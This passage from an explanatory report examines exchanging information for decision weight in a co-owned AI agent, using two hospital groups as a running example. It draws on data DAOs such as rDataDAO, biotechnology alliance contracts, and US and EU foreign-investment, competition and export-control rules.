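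This resembles disclosure for weight, but the votes usually concern what the group does with its data. Members of rDataDAO, the Reddit collective, could vote to sell the data to AI companies, start a rival to Reddit or press Reddit for payment, according to The Block's *Paradigm-backed startup Vana launches DAO letting Reddit users control their personal data*. Harbour would instead gain influence over the decisions that its information improves.

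#### How the collective scores contributions

rDataDAO measures a contribution by the member's karma, the points that Reddit users earn when others approve of their posts. Members post a code on their Reddit profile to prove that the account is theirs, as ChainCatcher's *The first data DAO behind the AI era, Vana* explains. Other pools can choose different measures. The venture capital firm SCB 10X mentions the age of an account, the amount of data and a quality check by a language model.

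Karma is quick to check, and most early members had earned theirs before the tokens existed, so they had no reason to inflate it. But karma measures popularity rather than information. A thousand popular jokes are worth nothing under the formula for the value of information if the model has already learned from a million similar ones. An account with little karma but detailed posts about a rare disease could be worth much more.

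If Northfield gave Harbour weight for each laboratory sample, Harbour would have a similar reason to supply many samples that all show the same thing. Northfield should instead base the weight on how much the samples improve the agent's orders, even though that is harder to measure.

#### What happens when new members join

rDataDAO's *Tokenomics* describes a fixed supply of 30 million voting tokens. The collective distributed 20 million in its first phase, in which 21,000 people uploaded data. That is about 950 tokens each on average, or less than 0.005% of the votes. Winn gives a much higher figure of more than 140,000 contributors, which is close to the 141,000 people who, by rDataDAO's account, had only expressed interest.

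Later phases dilute the early members. Someone who held 1% of the first 20 million tokens would hold 0.67% once all 30 million were in circulation. To make up for this, the new data would have to make the collection worth at least 1.5 times as much. rDataDAO expected members to accept the dilution because the new data would offset it, but many objected.

The collective responded with *staking*, which rewards members for locking up their tokens. Because the supply is fixed, every token paid to an existing member leaves one fewer for future contributors. Staking can therefore protect early members only by making it harder to pay for new data.

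A third hospital group would create the same conflict. If Northfield and Harbour have weights of 0.4 and 0.6 and give up a total of 0.2 to a newcomer in proportion to those weights, they are left with 0.32 and 0.48. Northfield might have refused its original trade with Harbour if it had expected to end up with 0.32. The groups should agree beforehand how much each will give up to a newcomer and what the newcomer's information must add.

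#### How many members vote, and what their votes bind

Unwrapped, a collective of Spotify users, has completed a sale of data. Vana Foundation's *Spotify Users Vote to Sell Their Data* reports that 99.48% of votes favoured licensing a dataset to SoloAI, a company that makes music with AI, but doesn't give the turnout. Slashdot's *Spotify Peeved After 10,000 Users Sold Data To Build AI Tools* quotes a report that the group had about 10,000 members at the time and sold part of its data for $55,000, or about $5 per member. Gizmodo instead reports more than 10,000 voters and more than 18,000 members. Turnout was about 56% if both Gizmodo figures refer to the same date, but nobody outside the group can tell whether they do.

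The vote led to a real sale, so it bound the collective, but it had no hold over Spotify, which said the project broke its developer terms and might infringe its trademark. Harbour could face a similar objection from patients or suppliers with rights over its records. Northfield should ask for proof that Harbour is allowed to share the results before giving up any weight in exchange for them.

Members may also have votes without ownership. rDataDAO states in its white paper that its token gives no ownership or profit rights. Members can vote on proposals and elect "senators", according to rDataDAO's *Legal and Regulatory Considerations*. They can also lose those votes. When the collective planned to move its tokens to Vana's own blockchain, the terms posted on the voting platform Goverland provided that old tokens would stop carrying votes once the move was complete.

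An undated plan called *Tokenomics* proposed a separate token for ownership of a model trained on Reddit data. Half the supply would go to public buyers and 30% to the Reddit collective's treasury. The shares set aside for partners, development, fees and early buyers bring the total to 140%, so nobody could carry out the plan as written. Even so, it shows how quickly the people who supplied the data could become minority owners.

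People who buy tokens can also gain influence without contributing information. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance* studies the conflicts between large and small holders when each token carries one vote. Northfield and Harbour could prevent this by barring transfers of weight outside the partnership.

In 2025, Vana announced a plan with the company Flower Labs to build Collective-1, a general-purpose model that its contributors would own. If contributors could vote on how the model behaves, it would test the exchange of disclosure for voting weight much better than the existing collectives do. Those collectives show only that many people will exchange data for votes, and these people may have lost little by sharing their data.

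### Control in biotechnology alliances

Biotechnology firms often know far more about a possible drug than the large pharmaceutical companies that fund their research. Their contracts divide up decision rights, such as the right to manage clinical trials, manufacture the drug or end the project. Economists can compare hundreds of these contracts, but only a few large AI partnerships exist.

In *The Control of Technology Alliances* (1998), Josh Lerner and Robert Merges analysed 200 contracts. They tested Aghion and Tirole's theory that control should go to the research firm when its effort matters most, but that a firm short of cash may have to give control to its funder anyway. They found that research firms with more money kept more control. The evidence was ambiguous on whether firms with more advanced projects did too.

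Harbour should not expect control just because it is better informed. If it urgently needed Northfield's money, it might have to both disclose its results and give up weight. In the 1998 study, richer firms may also have had better projects, but a later study found a similar pattern when money was scarce across the industry.

In *Do Equity Financing Cycles Matter?* (2003), Lerner, Hilary Shane and Alexander Tsai studied 200 agreements that biotechnology firms signed between 1980 and 1995. When the firms found it hard to raise money on the stock market, contracts were more likely to give most of the control to the larger partner. Those alliances were significantly less successful, and the partners were more likely to renegotiate them if markets recovered.

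This suggests that the stronger side can take more control than is good for it. It also gives Northfield a reason to agree in advance on when the groups will review their weights, especially if one of them signs during a financial crisis.

Contracts can also protect a funder who can't observe the research. In *Contractibility and the Design of Research Agreements* (2010), Lerner and Ulrike Malmendier considered a firm that might spend its partner's money on other projects. In their model, the funder should have the right to end the agreement and take broad rights to the work if the firm does this. Ending the agreement must also cost the funder something, or the funder would end it just to seize the results. In about 580 research agreements, they found that such termination rights were more common when the partners could not specify the research precisely in a contract.

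Northfield could use the same idea if it paid for Harbour's laboratory. It could have the right to stop paying and keep the data collected so far, in return for a fee large enough to discourage it from leaving as soon as the first useful results arrived.

The evidence is mixed on whether informed firms sell their worst projects, as the lemons problem predicts. Gary Pisano found in 1997 that projects developed with a partner failed more often than those biotechnology firms developed alone. In a study of more than 900 firms between 1988 and 2000, Patricia Danzon, Sean Nicholson and Nuno Pereira found that partnered projects failed less often in later clinical trials, especially when the partner was a large company. A large partner may choose projects more carefully or run better trials, so neither result directly measures the sellers' honesty.

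These alliances support dividing control by type of decision and letting the funder leave at a price. Clinical trials also give both partners a result they can check, whereas the hospital groups would have one only after each winter. The alliances don't test the exchange of weight, because their contracts give each decision to one partner or require both to agree.

### Legal limits on the trade

The law could forbid the exchange even if Northfield and Harbour agreed on every term. Foreign-investment rules matter if one owner is foreign, competition law if the owners are rivals, and export controls if the information has military or other sensitive uses. All three change often, so the owners should check the current rules when they sign and again before each disclosure. The details below are from 2025 or earlier.

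#### Foreign-investment review

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can review deals that give a foreigner control of a US business, and the president can block them. Since 2020, its regulations have also covered some investments without control. The business must work with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, and the investor must gain at least one of three things:

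- access to important technical information that is not public;
- a seat on the board, or the right to observe or nominate someone to it;
- a role in important decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data, other than by voting shares.

Access to technical information is therefore enough for CFIUS to review a deal, even if the investor has no decision rights. Suppose the hospital groups own their agent through a US company, Northfield is foreign, and the agent uses a critical technology. CFIUS can review the deal if Northfield acquires a small stake together with access to the agent's secret design. Financial results don't count as technical information, so Northfield could still learn how much money the agent saves.

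A change in an existing foreign owner's rights can also be reviewed if it gives that owner control or one of the three listed rights. A trade in weight could do this even if neither group buys a share. However, the rules apply to investments, so they would not normally cover a contract to exchange information if the foreign party held no stake and gained no control.

Some investments require a filing at least 30 days before completion. In a simultaneous exchange, the records and the weight would then have to stay in escrow until the groups had clearance.

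#### Competition law

US law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Exchanging information can violate this law if it helps rivals coordinate, and courts consider both the kind of information and the number of competitors. Sharing Harbour's forecast of infections is fairly safe, but sharing its planned prices, wages or purchases would be much riskier.

US hospitals used to have clearer guidance. The authorities offered a safe harbour for surveys of prices and wages if a third party collected the data, the data were more than three months old, at least five providers contributed to each figure and no provider accounted for more than a quarter of it. They withdrew that guidance in 2023 and their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. Even under the old guidance, two hospital groups could not have met the five-provider condition.

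The European Commission's 2023 guidelines treat even a one-way disclosure as possible collusion if a competitor accepts it. They also describe a remedy, the *clean team*, whose members handle sensitive information but take no part in their company's commercial decisions. Northfield's inspecting agent could do the same job, provided it deleted what it saw.

Keeping the information inside the shared agent may not solve the problem. The US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to competing landlords, over its use of their private data. The landlords didn't need to see one another's records for the software to use them. A settlement proposed in November 2025 would stop RealPage from using rivals' current private data to recommend rents and would let it train its models only on data at least a year old. Forecasting infections is different from setting prices, but the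 hospital groups should not let their agent gradually take on pricing.

Competition authorities also look at who influences whom. In March 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided not to investigate Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger. It accepted that Microsoft could influence OpenAI's commercial policy but did not find that Microsoft had gained control. A series of small trades in weight could eventually move a co-owner from influence to control.

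#### Export controls

The US Export Administration Regulations restrict the release of certain technology to foreigners. Showing it to a foreign national inside the United States, or describing it in conversation, can count as an export. Whether the owner needs a licence depends on the technology, the recipient's nationality and the intended use. Information that is already public is generally exempt.

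Most hospital records would raise no problem, but some technology for working with dangerous pathogens would. Two states sharing a military AI system would face much stricter rules. Northfield may then be unable to inspect what it is buying, no matter how much weight it offers.

Encryption helps only in part. Sending controlled technology abroad is not an export if the technology stays encrypted from sender to recipient and the transfer meets certain technical conditions. But a secure environment has to decrypt the information to use it, so the exemption may not apply if that environment is in another country or foreign staff can access the decrypted information.

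The rules can also change after the owners sign. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed AI models, and in May it announced that it would rescind the rule. The department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. If Harbour is due to disclose information in stages, the contract should specify what happens to the decision weight already transferred if a later disclosure becomes illegal.

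The next table applies the three sets of rules to the steps of a trade.

| Step | If one owner is foreign | If the owners are rivals | If the technology is controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour shows Northfield its information | CFIUS may review it if access comes with a stake in a sensitive US business | Safer for infection forecasts than for prices or wages | A foreign recipient may need a licence |
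| Only the agent receives the information | Review is less likely if the foreign owner has no access | Still risky if the agent sets prices for both | Depends on where the agent runs and who can open it |
| Northfield gives Harbour more weight | The change in rights may itself be open to review | Authorities may treat enough influence as a merger | No licence needed if no technology changes hands |
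| One owner buys the other out | Open to review if a foreign owner gains control of a US business | Large deals may need merger clearance | A foreign buyer may need a licence to receive the agent |
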